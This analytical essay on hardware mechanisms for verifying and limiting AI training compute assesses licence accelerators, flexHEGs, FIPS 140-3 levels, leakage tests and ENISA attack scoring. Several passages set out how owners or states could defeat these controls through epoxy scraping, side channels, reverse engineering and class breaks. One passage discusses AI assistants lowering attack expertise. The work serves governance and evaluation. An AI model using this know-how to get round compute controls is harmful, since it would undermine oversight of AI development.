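Even with perfect hardware, the record covers only the workloads the developer chose to record. It can prove that a safety test ran on a certain model, but the developer could still run other workloads without attestation. To rule that out, an auditor would also need to account for the rest of the chips' working time.

### Checking rules beside the accelerator

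A flexHEG moves the checking to a separate guarantee processor in a protected enclosure. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which also recomputes a random sample of the accelerator's results. The accelerator can then be a black box. After a training run, the guarantee processor can sign a statement that the run obeyed a rule, without revealing the model. It can also block a run that breaks a rule.

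Governments could change the rules later, but the processor would accept an update only if enough of them had signed it. The list of authorised signers is therefore an asset, because anyone who could replace it could rewrite all the rules. The identity key, the clock and the checking logic are in the same enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, since a government could rely on the rules wherever the chip was. But if someone broke the enclosure, a regulator that had dropped location checks for this reason would have neither the rules nor the checks to rely on.

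### Finding out later or stopping it now

Petrie and Aarne hold that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, as long as large-scale tampering is sure to be detected. A guarantee about future use requires a tamper response, because the owner might break the rule openly. For a licence, the response has to disable the chip, not just erase its identity key. Protecting weights from theft also requires a tamper response, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can't get stolen weights back.

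| Mechanism | What the hardware must protect | Evidence or response |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Identity key | Evidence, if inspectors can reach the chip |
| Renewable licence | Authority's public key, allowance counter, stopping logic; also the record of used licences, the random number generator or a clock, depending on the design | Response that disables the chip |
| Metering | Operation counter, identity key | Evidence for a report, response for a fixed limit |
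| Workload attestation | Identity key, secure boot | Evidence |
| Confidential processing | Model weights and the keys that encrypt them | Response that erases them |
| FlexHEG | Rule-checking logic, list of signers, identity key, clock | Evidence for claims about the past, response for commitments about the future |

Wherever the table lists "evidence", someone has to examine the right machine. In the Super Micro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, while the real ones were in China. Seals on the replicas would have been intact. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. They also propose random recalls, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or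 similar office.

### Attackers who hide and attackers who don't

A covert attacker must avoid discovery, whereas an overt attacker does not mind being seen to break the rules. Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic regulation as covert. They expect such a company to confide in only a few employees, because others might talk, and to tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. But they also mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests.

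States that want others to believe they are keeping a treaty would tamper in secret too, but they could assign hundreds of specialists to the job. They might also help design the hardware and leave a weakness in it. A state may also openly abandon a treaty that relies on chips to enforce its limits. It could then put thousands of experts to work on its own accelerators, and it would have no reason to repair the seals it broke to hide the tampering.

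Ansari classifies attackers by their abilities instead. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence checks, which existing techniques such as secure boot can address in principle. Well-resourced non-state groups, working where the authorities leave them alone, can also use side-channel attacks and voltage faults. Ansari doubts that the tiny checking blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switches would have room for defences against those two methods. States have laboratories that can edit circuits and reverse engineer whole chips. Ansari wants circumvention to cost the first two groups more than compliance, and wants attacks by states to leave traces that inspectors can find.

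A regulator needs to know what an attacker can do and whether the attacker has to hide the tampering. A group that smuggles chips into a country without inspections has less equipment than a state but can break seals just as freely, so tamper evidence would do little against it. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for protection against attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors", which leaves open whether the state has to hide its tampering.

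### Whether attacks by states scale

Ansari's standard for states rests on the claim that their physical attacks don't scale. Ansari calls editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time "economically implausible even for highly capable actors", but gives no cost per chip to support this.

To evade licences, an attacker would need to defeat them on the order of thousands of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators, and Meta used 16,000 for the largest Llama 3 model. A location check also forces the attacker to extract a key from every chip whose location they want to fake. Stealing weights, however, may require only one successful attack, so the number of chips offers no protection against it.

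Petrie and Aarne point out that whether thousands of attacks are plausible depends on the success rate, the available equipment, and the time and money needed for each chip. They think a state could set up "systematic processes" for disabling the protection on many accelerators. Huang was not writing about AI chips, but his figure of tens of thousands of dollars for each further key is roughly the price of an accelerator. A state that badly wanted a forbidden training run might well pay that much on top of the price of each chip.

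A more serious problem is that Ansari lists full reverse engineering alongside circuit editing. An attacker has to repeat circuit editing on every chip, but has to reverse engineer a design only once. If that work uncovers a firmware flaw, the attacker can use it on every chip of that type without opening another, so the physical attack leads to a class break. A voltage fault that took months to develop could also lead to one, since repeating it might need only cheap equipment and a few minutes per chip.

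Ansari's claim is more convincing for a covert state that has to edit each chip by hand. It would need many specialists and machines, and every altered chip would be evidence that an inspector could find. An overt state has neither problem, and tamper evidence, the standard Ansari recommends, would only confirm what the state had already announced. Ansari also considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would be in every chip of a production run. Tests of a chip's resistance to outside attackers could easily miss it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the problem with a design in which rivals would rely on network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring, so that they don't have to trust any digital part in common.

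### A claim that a laboratory could reject

For the licence accelerator, suppose that a regulator wants to prevent smugglers from training a large model. The attackers belong to Ansari's middle group, own the chips and don't need to hide. The manufacturer could make the following claim, with numbers that are only examples:

> Five specialists in hardware attacks receive the public documentation, fifty accelerators of the production model, which they may destroy, and instruments worth up to $3 million. They have six months to develop a method of running the accelerator without a licence. Two technicians then apply the method to ten new accelerators for five working days. The technicians will not get eight or more of the ten to run a standard training job for 24 hours at over a tenth of normal speed after the allowance has run out. The specialists also will not find any method that works on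 a new accelerator without opening the server. This claim expires two years after the test.

The asset is the licence check, so extracting the chip's attestation key would not refute the claim. A regulator that also relied on attestation would need a second claim that counts key extraction as a failure.

The threshold of eight chips in a week is based on the size of a training run. At that rate, five pairs of technicians would need about a year to unlock as many accelerators as DeepSeek used, and would ruin about 500 more. A regulator that considered a year too short could set the threshold at four chips. If the specialists unlock one chip after months of work, the claim still holds, because one accelerator can't train a large model. But a single success refutes the claim if the method doesn't require opening the server, because the method might spread to every accelerator as a download.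 The speed limit is there because some licensing schemes would slow an unlicensed chip down instead of stopping it. One scheme that Ansari describes leaves the chip with 1 percent of its performance.

The laboratory can reject this claim by producing the unlocked chips. If it accepts the claim, the regulator still has to judge how much more capable the smugglers might be than the test team. For a state acting openly with thousands of experts, that judgement would be mostly guesswork, since no laboratory could assemble a comparable team. The claim also doesn't cover theft of the authority's signing key, licences that smugglers obtain under a false name, or a backdoor added at the factory. The regulator would have to guard against those with measures outside the chip.

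## Testing hardware against a fixed list of requirements

Testing the example claim about the licence accelerator would occupy five specialists for six months, and another team might get a different result. Checking whether the hardware has the features on a fixed list is cheaper and more repeatable. The best-known list for devices that hold cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3, the latest edition of a US government standard. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial device to reach the standard's highest level, under an earlier edition.

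FIPS 140-3 has few requirements of its own. According to a 2019 Federal Register notice, it applies the international standards ISO/IEC 19790, which lists the requirements, and ISO/IEC 24759, which describes how a laboratory should test them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the US standard, can change or add to the list where ISO/IEC 19790 allows it. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, the switch from the previous standard followed about a decade of consultation. Critics of that standard complained that it was aimed at outdated technology, ignored attacks through software flaws or through a device's own commands, and missed some methods of side-channel analysis.

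### From the laboratory to the certificate

The vendor submits a cryptographic module, which can be a complete product, a component of one, or just software. The vendor also supplies design documents, source code and a security policy, which is a public description of the module and the rules for operating it. ISO/IEC 19790 sets requirements in eleven areas, such as physical security, key management and self-tests. The laboratory gives the module a level from 1 to 4 in each area, and the lowest is its overall level. A module can therefore have a higher level in one area than it has overall. For example, some of Apple's modules on NIST's list have "SL2/PHY3" in their names, which apparently means level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security.

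Most of the tests have a definite answer. The tester checks, for instance, that the module encrypts correctly, that it refuses to work after failing a self-test, and that lifting a cover erases the keys. The tester stops at the end of the list, whereas a laboratory doing a demanding Common Criteria evaluation would go on to look for the easiest way to steal a key.

The laboratory then sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with a Canadian agency. According to NIST, the programme has no detailed information about the module until then. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that the laboratory must pay a fee before the review can start, and that the report then waits until a reviewer is free. This process can take more than a year. The ENFORCER R2, a key-protecting device made by Private Machines, was already waiting for review in September 2025,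 according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It received its certificate on 9 November 2026.

The certificate confirms that the module conforms to the standard. NIST's *Validated Modules* points out that the standard has no requirements for a module's supply chain, so the programme does not check for factory backdoors, which Ansari considers the most serious threat from states. Vendors write the product descriptions on the certificates, and NIST does not verify them. The certificates in NIST (2025) also disclaim any reliability test or warranty. A product may carry the label only while it uses the validated version of the module, so when a vendor corrects a firmware flaw, customers may have to choose between the flawed certified version and a corrected version that is not yet certified.

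### What each level would stop

The table applies the physical requirements of ISO/IEC 19790 to the licence accelerator, whose owner is the attacker.

| Level | What the module must have | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Open it and attach instruments |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and seals or coatings that show tampering | Open it, leaving traces for an inspector to find |
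| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, sensors that erase the keys when a cover or door opens, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature | Cut or scrape through a part that has no sensor |
| 4 | Sensors on every side that erase the keys after any breach, active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and defences against fault injection | Exploit flaws in firmware or commands, and possibly measure side channels |

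Even a program can reach level 1, as Verbauwhede notes, because its only real demand is an approved cryptographic algorithm.

Nvidia's H100 was validated at level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation. NIST's list dates the certificate to 28 July 2026, about four years after Nvidia launched the chip. Level 2 requires only tamper evidence, which would do little against smugglers in a country where no one inspects the chips.

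Level 3 sounds much stronger than it is. Anderson describes a "huge gap" between levels 3 and 4 in the earlier editions, and says that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. The gap arose because IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the US government adopted the first three as levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as level 4. Many of the better commercial products were then designed to fall between levels 3 and 4, at what the industry called level 3.5 or 3+.

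One common protection below level 4 is potting, which embeds the circuit in a block of hard epoxy. Someone with a short period of unsupervised access can scrape the epoxy away with a knife and lower a probe onto a chip. In theory the scraping should damage the components, but according to Anderson, avoiding this only takes patience. The owner of an accelerator can take as long as he likes and practise on other chips first.

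Level 4 requires sensors all around the module, and some designs are much better than others. An early IBM system used loops of thin wire in epoxy. An attacker can slowly erode the epoxy with a sandblaster until the wires show, then connect a bypass around them. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid to expose a live, battery-powered chip behind similar wires in the Vasco Digipass 270, a commercial device. For the 4758, IBM put four overlapping zigzag conductors into a plastic sheet and embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so that an intruder would struggle even to find the conductors. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware, although he and a colleague extracted secrets from it through its ordinary commands.

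IBM intended the 4758 to stop what it called funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists and buy the most advanced tools. These are closer to the attackers a treaty must guard against than those the lower levels address. But Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how well current level 4 devices would withstand attackers backed by a state. Passing the listed tests doesn't show that a device would withstand them, since a state may have methods that aren't on the list.

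### Level 4 after September 2026

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, all from IBM and Private Machines. That count is out of date, because all remaining validations under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026. They included the level 4 validation for a version of IBM's 4769 coprocessor (NIST's *Certificate #4553*). IBM's older 4767, also at level 4, had already moved to the list when its validation expired (NIST's *Certificate #3164*).

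A historical validation does not mean that anyone has broken the device. NIST has a separate category, "revoked", for validations that are no longer valid. US agencies should not put historical modules into new systems, but they may keep them in existing ones after assessing the risk. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, advises providers to record a historical module as an open vulnerability. An IBM coprocessor that nobody has publicly broken can therefore be listed as a vulnerability when a level 2 module with a newer certificate is not. The move to historical status gives a regulator no new evidence about the IBM device's strength, although new attacks have had more time to appear since an older certificate was issued.

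It is uncertain how many products now hold level 4. NIST's active list had 754 entries in mid-November 2026, but it does not show their levels. It names no IBM coprocessor, though three of its entries lack both a vendor and a product name. The most likely level 4 device is the ENFORCER R2, because its predecessor, the R1, has a level 4 enclosure according to the vendor's description in NIST's *Certificate #3932*. There could be only one level 4 product, or none. More may follow, since FedRAMP reported 285 modules in review and another 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026. Anyone who needs level 4 hardware has to check the individual certificate for both the physical security level and the overall level.

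### Measuring leakage

Intrusion sensors don't detect a side-channel attack, so laboratories need another way to test for leaks. ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for this. In its main test for encryption, the laboratory makes two groups of recordings of the chip's power consumption. In the first group, the chip encrypts the same input every time, and in the second it encrypts random inputs with the same key. If power consumption doesn't depend on the data, the two groups should have the same average at every instant, apart from noise.

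The laboratory compares the averages with a *t*-statistic, which is the difference of the means divided by its standard error:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two averages at one instant, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of recordings. A chip usually fails if *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Without a leak, noise produces such a value at a given instant about seven times in a million.

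Suppose that a chip leaks slightly, so that the averages differ by 0.01 standard deviations. With *n* recordings in each group and the same spread in both, the expected value is

*t* = 0.01 × √(*n*/2).

For 10,000 recordings per group, this gives 0.01 × 70.7, or about 0.7, which is indistinguishable from noise. To reach 4.5, the square root has to be 450, so the laboratory needs 405,000 recordings per group. Even then, the chip has a 50% chance of passing, because noise is as likely to lower the measured value as to raise it.

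| Recordings per group | Expected *t* | Chance that the test finds the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 | less than 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | about 1% |
| 405,000 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | more than 99% |

The chip is the same in every row, so whether it passes depends on the number of recordings. A pass means that any leak was probably too small for that many recordings to reveal, and a regulator who doesn't know the number learns very little from it.

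The owner of an accelerator can take more recordings than the laboratory does. At a thousand recordings a second, 405,000 per group would take less than 15 minutes. If placing a probe closer to the chip doubles the difference between the groups from 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations, the owner needs only about 101,000 per group. Extracting a key may take many more recordings than finding a leak, but the owner has months to collect them.

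### Errors in both directions

*A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (Whitnall and Oswald, 2019) found serious problems with the statistics in the standard's first edition. That edition, from 2016, set sample sizes of 10,000 recordings for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whitnall and Oswald objected that fixed sample sizes can be too small to detect small leaks reliably, so a leaking chip can pass. The table shows how severe this problem can be.

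They also pointed to the opposite error, the false alarm. A laboratory tests every instant of a recording separately, and each test can raise a false alarm. At a rate of seven in a million per test, a recording with 10,000 independent instants has about a 7 percent chance of producing at least one. With a million instants, a false alarm is almost certain. Neighbouring instants are not independent, so the true rates are lower. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more leaks. Reducing both errors requires more recordings, and Whitnall and Oswald recommend calculating how many from the size of the leak the test is meant to find.

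ISO published a second edition in 2024, but no revision can remove the need to choose the smallest leak the test should detect, because no finite number of recordings will reveal an arbitrarily small leak.

Comparing averages also misses some leaks. If masking splits a secret bit into two random shares, the chip's average power consumption while it handles either share does not depend on the bit. A perfectly masked chip therefore passes the test however many recordings are compared, although an attacker who combines measurements of both shares can still learn the bit. Laboratories can test for such combinations, but they must then check pairs of instants, of which there are many more than single instants. A chip can also fail the test without being exploitable, because the difference may arise while the chip is loading its input, which the attacker often knows anyway.

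The US programme has not generally required even this test. ISO/IEC 19790 calls for leakage testing at levels 3 and 4 but lets the national authority decide which tests count. NIST uses a separate publication, SP 800-140F, to list the accepted tests, and it named none when it appeared in 2020. As long as it names none, a module can reach any level without passing an ISO/IEC 17825 test. FIPS 140-2 was no stricter. It covered power analysis under "mitigation of other attacks", and the certificates for the 4767 and the 4769 mark that area "N/A", even though both devices are certified at overall level 4. The devices may have good defences against side-channel attacks, but these certificates provide no evidence of them.

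### Erasing a key and stopping a chip

A fixed list works best where engineers already know a weakness and have a test for it. The smartcard whose random number generator produced almost all ones at a low voltage is one example. A level 3 module must either react to abnormal voltage or have passed a test under it, and FIPS 140-3 also requires modules to check their source of randomness for obvious faults. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a module has these features. A buyer can then compare products from different vendors, and a vendor can't leave out an expensive sensor unnoticed. A regulator choosing between accelerators would learn more from these results than from the vendors' marketing.

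The standard's requirements reflect the needs of its usual customers, who want to protect their own keys. When the ENFORCER R1 detects tampering, it immediately erases its secrets. If an accelerator designed to run only with a licence did no more than this, it could meet every physical requirement of level 4 and still run without a licence. A regulator would have to add a requirement that the chip stop working when it detects tampering, and a test for this.

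A certificate's conditions can also be a problem. The validation of IBM's 4769 applied only "when operated in FIPS mode". A bank would normally want that mode, but the owner of an accelerator might prefer one with fewer restrictions. The authority would therefore need an attestation that the chip was running the validated firmware in the validated mode, or a design that offered no other mode.

Finally, a list can contain a mistake or a deliberate weakness. Anderson notes that the US standard included Dual EC, a random number generator known to contain a backdoor for the National Security Agency. Until NIST withdrew the generator, a module that used it could conform to the standard, no matter how carefully a laboratory tested the module. A rival state asked to rely on US-validated accelerators would have good reason to examine the list as well as the chips.

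## Rating hardware by the effort an attack needs

In a demanding Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory attacks the product and estimates how much time, skill and equipment someone else would need to repeat the attack. It converts the estimate into points, and the total is called the attack potential. A smartcard chip earns the top rating if every successful attack the laboratory can find scores at least 31 points.

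### The security target and the assurance level

The vendor first writes a security target, which lists the assets the product protects, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products, such as passport chips or payment terminals.

The laboratory evaluates only what the security target claims. For the licence accelerator, a vendor could name the attestation key as the sole asset. An attacker who ran the chip without a licence, but without compromising the key, would then not have disproved any claim. A vendor could also assume that the chip stands in a guarded room, which would exclude its owner as an attacker. Both certificates would be accurate but of very little use to a regulator.

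The best-known number on a certificate is the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. Verbauwhede explains that it depends on the effort put into the evaluation, from basic functional tests at EAL1 to a formally verified design at EAL7. Much of this effort goes into checking the product against its documentation, so a vendor can reach a higher level by documenting the same chip more thoroughly.

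Resistance to attack has its own class of requirements, called AVA, which Verbauwhede considers the most important class for hardware. Its grades, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, show how thoroughly the laboratory looked for weaknesses and how capable an attacker the product should withstand. Under the European Commission's consolidated certification rules (2025), the grade applies to the product "in its operational environment", so if the evaluation assumes a guarded room, this grade too holds only under that assumption.

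A product's AVA_VAN level can be higher than its EAL requires. EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, but the EU's rules for digital wallets require EAL4 together with an analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5, because the device they cover protects the wallet's keys. Vendors advertise such a combination as "EAL4+", but the plus sign only means that they added something to the standard package, possibly just a procedure for correcting flaws.

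### How an attack earns its points

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes one scoring method for smartcards and similar chips, and another for larger devices in a protective enclosure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the current versions binding for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025.

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker develops the attack and demonstrates that it works. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the first attacker's instructions to repeat it on another chip. The laboratory scores each phase and adds the scores. It often estimates the exploitation score without carrying out that phase.

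| Factor | Examples, with points for developing the attack and for repeating it |
|---|---|
| Time | Under a week: 2 and 4. Over a month: 5 and 8 |
| Expertise | Proficient person: 2 and 2. Expert: 5 and 4. Experts in several fields: 7 and 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 and 0. Under a non-disclosure agreement: 2 and 2. Confined to small teams at the developer: 6 and 5 |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10: 0 and 0. Fewer than 30: 1 and 2. More than 100: 3 and 6 |
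| Equipment | Standard, up to €10,000: 1 and 2. Specialised, up to €200,000: 3 and 4. Bespoke, above that: 5 and 6 |
| Special test chips | Not needed: 0. Never leave the developer: 9 (development only) |

The easiest attack determines the rating.

| Points | The chip resists attackers whose potential is | AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 1 or 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
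| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

If an attack would take too long to be useful, the laboratory can call it "not practical", which counts as high whatever the other factors are. ENISA gives the example of a card for an online service whose operator blocks a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card held a key shared by the whole system, even a year's work might be worthwhile. The licence accelerator has its own key, but the attacker owns the accelerator and won't report it missing, so a slow attack could still be useful.

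The points for chips also need care when applied to accelerators, because ENISA chose them with cheap smartcards in mind. An attack that ruins nine smartcards scores zero for this factor, and so would one that ruins nine accelerators, even though the smartcards cost almost nothing and the accelerators cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### One attack, three scores

Suppose the licence accelerator keeps its attestation key in a small security block, comparable to a smartcard chip, and a laboratory finds a way to extract the key. The attack is hypothetical, but the points used to rate it come from ENISA's tables.

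An expert needs more than a month to develop the attack. She uses a data sheet that the manufacturer supplies only under a non-disclosure agreement, ruins about twenty chips and needs an instrument that costs more than €200,000. Another expert with the same kind of instrument can then extract the key from a new chip in a few days. These factors add up to 32 points, so the chip gets a "high" rating.

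A few years later, several companies rent out the instrument by the hour, and the certification body agrees to treat it as specialised equipment. Then somebody publishes the attack, including all the details specific to this chip. A newcomer can now reproduce the attack within a week, without the data sheet and with fewer than ten chips.

| Factor | New attack | Equipment for rent | Method also published |
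|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Chips needed | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Special test chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **28** | **22** |
| **Rating** | **High** | **Moderate** | **Enhanced-basic** |

The chip is the same in all three columns. It has lost ten points because attackers' circumstances have changed.

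Some of these points depend on judgement. ENISA bases its price bands on the purchase price and says only that evaluators "might" reconsider the bespoke category when attackers can rent the equipment. Anderson reports a rate of a hundred dollars an hour for a focused ion beam, so forty hours would cost about $4,000, which seems too little to count as bespoke. But a laboratory that kept the instrument in that category would give the published attack 26 points, and the chip would still rate as moderate. ENISA also says that an attack with bespoke equipment should score at least moderate, so reclassifying the instrument would remove this minimum as well.

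The table keeps expertise at the expert level because advanced instruments take long experience to operate. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that skilled reverse engineers are now scarcer than the tools for reconstructing a circuit. ENISA distinguishes an expert, who can turn a newly published paper into a working attack, from a proficient person, who needs a ready procedure and can adjust only the settings the manual describes. If the publication included a procedure simple enough for a proficient person, the total would fall to 17, which is only basic. A paper that omits the practical details therefore lowers a rating less than one that gives complete instructions.

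Design decisions can affect the score as much as the passage of time. If every accelerator contained the same secret key, the first attacker to extract it would have the key to all of them, and nobody would need to repeat the attack. ENISA gives no points for the second phase in this case, which is how its method accounts for a class break. The new attack would score 18 instead of 32, although it would be just as hard to develop.

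A manufacturer can also lose points by selling a less protected version of the same chip. Laboratories sometimes use test chips that have some protections turned off. An attack that needs these chips scores up to nine extra points if outsiders can't get them. ENISA tells laboratories to check for "sibling products", chips on the open market that would serve the same purpose. If a manufacturer enforced licences only on exported accelerators, the domestic version might be a sibling product.

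Keeping a design secret also raises its rating. An attack gets six points for requiring information restricted to small teams at the developer. Rival states that rely on the same accelerator would want to inspect its design for backdoors, but letting them do so would lower its rating. Sharing the design might still be worthwhile, since a state with an informant at the manufacturer could already have the information.

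### Whether AI lowers the expertise score

ENISA's document covers machine learning as an attack technique. An attacker trains a neural network on measurements from a chip with known secrets, then uses the network to extract secrets from another chip. Such attacks can defeat implementations that withstand conventional power analysis, even when that analysis combines several measurements to get around masking. Against RSA, one recording from the target may be enough. Training needs only what the method counts as standard equipment, which includes high-end graphics cards. The main obstacle is obtaining a chip with known secrets, which can add points to the attack's rating under "special test chips".

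None of this shows that AI makes up for missing skills. The attacker still has to set up the measurements and choose what to measure. An AI assistant that guided a less experienced person through the work could lower the expertise score, but ENISA's definitions of expertise don't mention assistants, and the document contains no measurements of their effect. If an assistant let a proficient person replace the expert in both phases, the new attack would score 27 instead of 32, and the rating would fall from high to moderate.

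A laboratory could measure this by giving the same chip to several proficient teams, some with an AI assistant and some without. Tests of how well AI models write code would be weaker evidence, because an expert in ENISA's sense may also need to operate complex instruments and interpret the images they produce.

### Devices in an enclosure

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025) covers hardware security modules and payment terminals, and would be the closer match for a flexHEG's enclosure. It has the same two phases as the smartcard method but assigns different points, and its high rating starts at 35. A high-end focused ion beam also counts as bespoke equipment in the smartcard method but as specialised equipment in the method for enclosures.

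For compute governance, the most important difference is a factor called window of opportunity, which gives points to an attack that requires long access to the device and so risks discovery. An attack that needs a week or more scores four points for developing it and another five for repeating it. These points make sense for a module in a bank's computer room, but they don't apply to an accelerator whose owner can spend a week alone with it without risking discovery. A device whose easiest attack scores 38 for a bank would therefore score 29 for a regulator, and its rating would drop from high to moderate. The smartcard method avoids this problem because it assumes that attackers can buy the card and take as long as they like.

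Working samples can also add many points in this method. One working device scores four points, and the laboratory multiplies this by five if the attack needs more than ten. An attack that needs eleven working devices can score 20 points for samples during development, more than half the points needed for a high rating. The smartcard method would give one point for the same number of samples. Eleven working payment terminals with live keys may be hard to collect, but a company with a thousand accelerators already has enough working devices for such an attack. A regulator using a rating from this method would need to know how many of the points came from these two factors.

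### Three months to find an attack

ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. The example claim about the licence accelerator allowed five specialists six months, or thirty person-months. A company that wants to train a forbidden model could easily spend more than that.

Budgets can be even tighter elsewhere. Mao (2025), in slides from the testing company Applus+, describes penetration tests of car electronics with very limited budgets, in which customers sometimes excluded hardware attacks that their own threat analysis had included. A vendor can't exclude attacks this way in a smartcard evaluation, because the laboratory must at least consider every attack in ENISA's catalogue and agree with the certification body on which ones to try.

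Evaluators have a good answer to the complaint about time. The score is an estimate of how long an attacker would need, and a laboratory can work much faster because the developer helps it. On a test chip with some protections turned off, it can search for weak spots without destroying one sample after another. On a chip with a known key, it can stop after recovering part of the key and calculate how long the rest would take. If its measurements support the calculation, it may award points for an attack of more than four months that it never completed. (ENISA says that intuition and lucky hits are not a sufficient basis.)

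This answer works for attacks that the laboratory has thought of. If nobody has thought of an attack by the end of the third month, the laboratory has nothing to extrapolate from, and the chip's rating doesn't account for that attack. The error can carry over to products built on the certified chip, because the laboratories that evaluate them rely on the chip's evaluation and are not supposed to repeat it.

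### The vendor as client

A laboratory known for strict scoring might lose business, because the vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory also has to justify its points to the vendor, who can challenge them before the certification body decides. If the vendor disputes an extrapolated time, the laboratory has to do more testing. A bank or regulator that later relies on the certificate has no similar chance to argue that a score is too high.

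Evaluators can point out that the certification body makes the final decision and that laboratories need accreditation. A laboratory that lost its accreditation over one weak chip would lose its other customers too. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) describes draft rules that clarify what independence and impartiality require of laboratories. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements* sets standards for competence, including that evaluators can read a microcontroller's source code and write their own software for penetration tests. According to slides from the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012), laboratories use common catalogues of attacks to keep their results consistent.

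These safeguards probably prevent a laboratory from approving an obviously weak chip, but they are less effective in close cases. For example, classing a rentable instrument as bespoke rather than specialised changes the score by four points, and a laboratory could honestly defend either choice. The client's wishes probably influence some of these decisions.

### The scope the vendor chooses

According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2024), an evaluation defines the asset, the configuration and the user's behaviour, but a real attacker may trick the staff, use the device in a configuration that the certificate excludes, or attack the manufacturer's development site.

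Evaluators reply that they do check some of these routes and that the exclusions are not secret. Laboratories audit the security of development and production sites, for example. A protection profile limits the vendor's freedom to leave out awkward requirements. Under the December 2025 amendment, ENISA must publish the security target for every certificate in EUCC, the EU's scheme based on the Common Criteria, so a buyer can read it to find out what the laboratory did not examine.

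That reply is less reassuring for accelerators, because the Commission's list of recommended protection profiles includes none for them. The list covers passports, SIM cards, payment terminals, hardware security modules and tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The closest match is a profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. A manufacturer could use it to certify the block that stores the accelerator's keys, but the certificate would not cover the circuits outside this block, which do the computing that a licence is supposed to limit.

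### Everything above 31 points

The top band has no upper limit, and it starts lower than its name suggests. Electronic Specifier's *Security certification and the impact of anti-tamper solutions*, which promotes a company's tamper sensors, explains how such sensors could raise a chip to that band. In its example, the attack takes an expert with bespoke equipment more than a month and scores 33 points for the two phases together. A good university laboratory could carry out such an attack.

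A state could assign specialists in several fields to the task for years, buy several kinds of bespoke instrument, obtain closely guarded design documents and use up hundreds of chips. An attack that needed all this in both phases would score 29 points for development and 35 for repetition, or 64 in total. A chip that only such an attack could break and the chip that the university laboratory could break would both have a high rating and could both get AVA_VAN.5. Even the points understate the difference, because the time score stops rising at four months and the price bands end at €200,000.

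Evaluators can fairly reply that the total distinguishes between these chips, and that no laboratory could test a state's attack anyway. But the AVA_VAN level on a certificate doesn't show the total. The laboratory records its calculation in a technical report for the certification body, and a regulator worried about states should ask for the easiest attack's total and how it was calculated. A total of 60 would be much more reassuring than a total of 32, though it would describe only the easiest attack the laboratory found.

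### How a European certificate ages

Implementing Regulation 2024/482 gives EUCC two assurance levels: "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. A chip can therefore be certified at level "high" without resisting attacks rated "high" in ENISA's method. After the rental and the publication, the chip in the example scores 22 points, which is enhanced-basic in that method. This is enough for AVA_VAN.3, so the chip could still qualify for an EU certificate at level "high". According to the European Commission, an applicant should document the product's intended use and the risks of that use, so that the assurance level suits both. An accelerator's manufacturer might not consider a hostile owner when describing the intended use.

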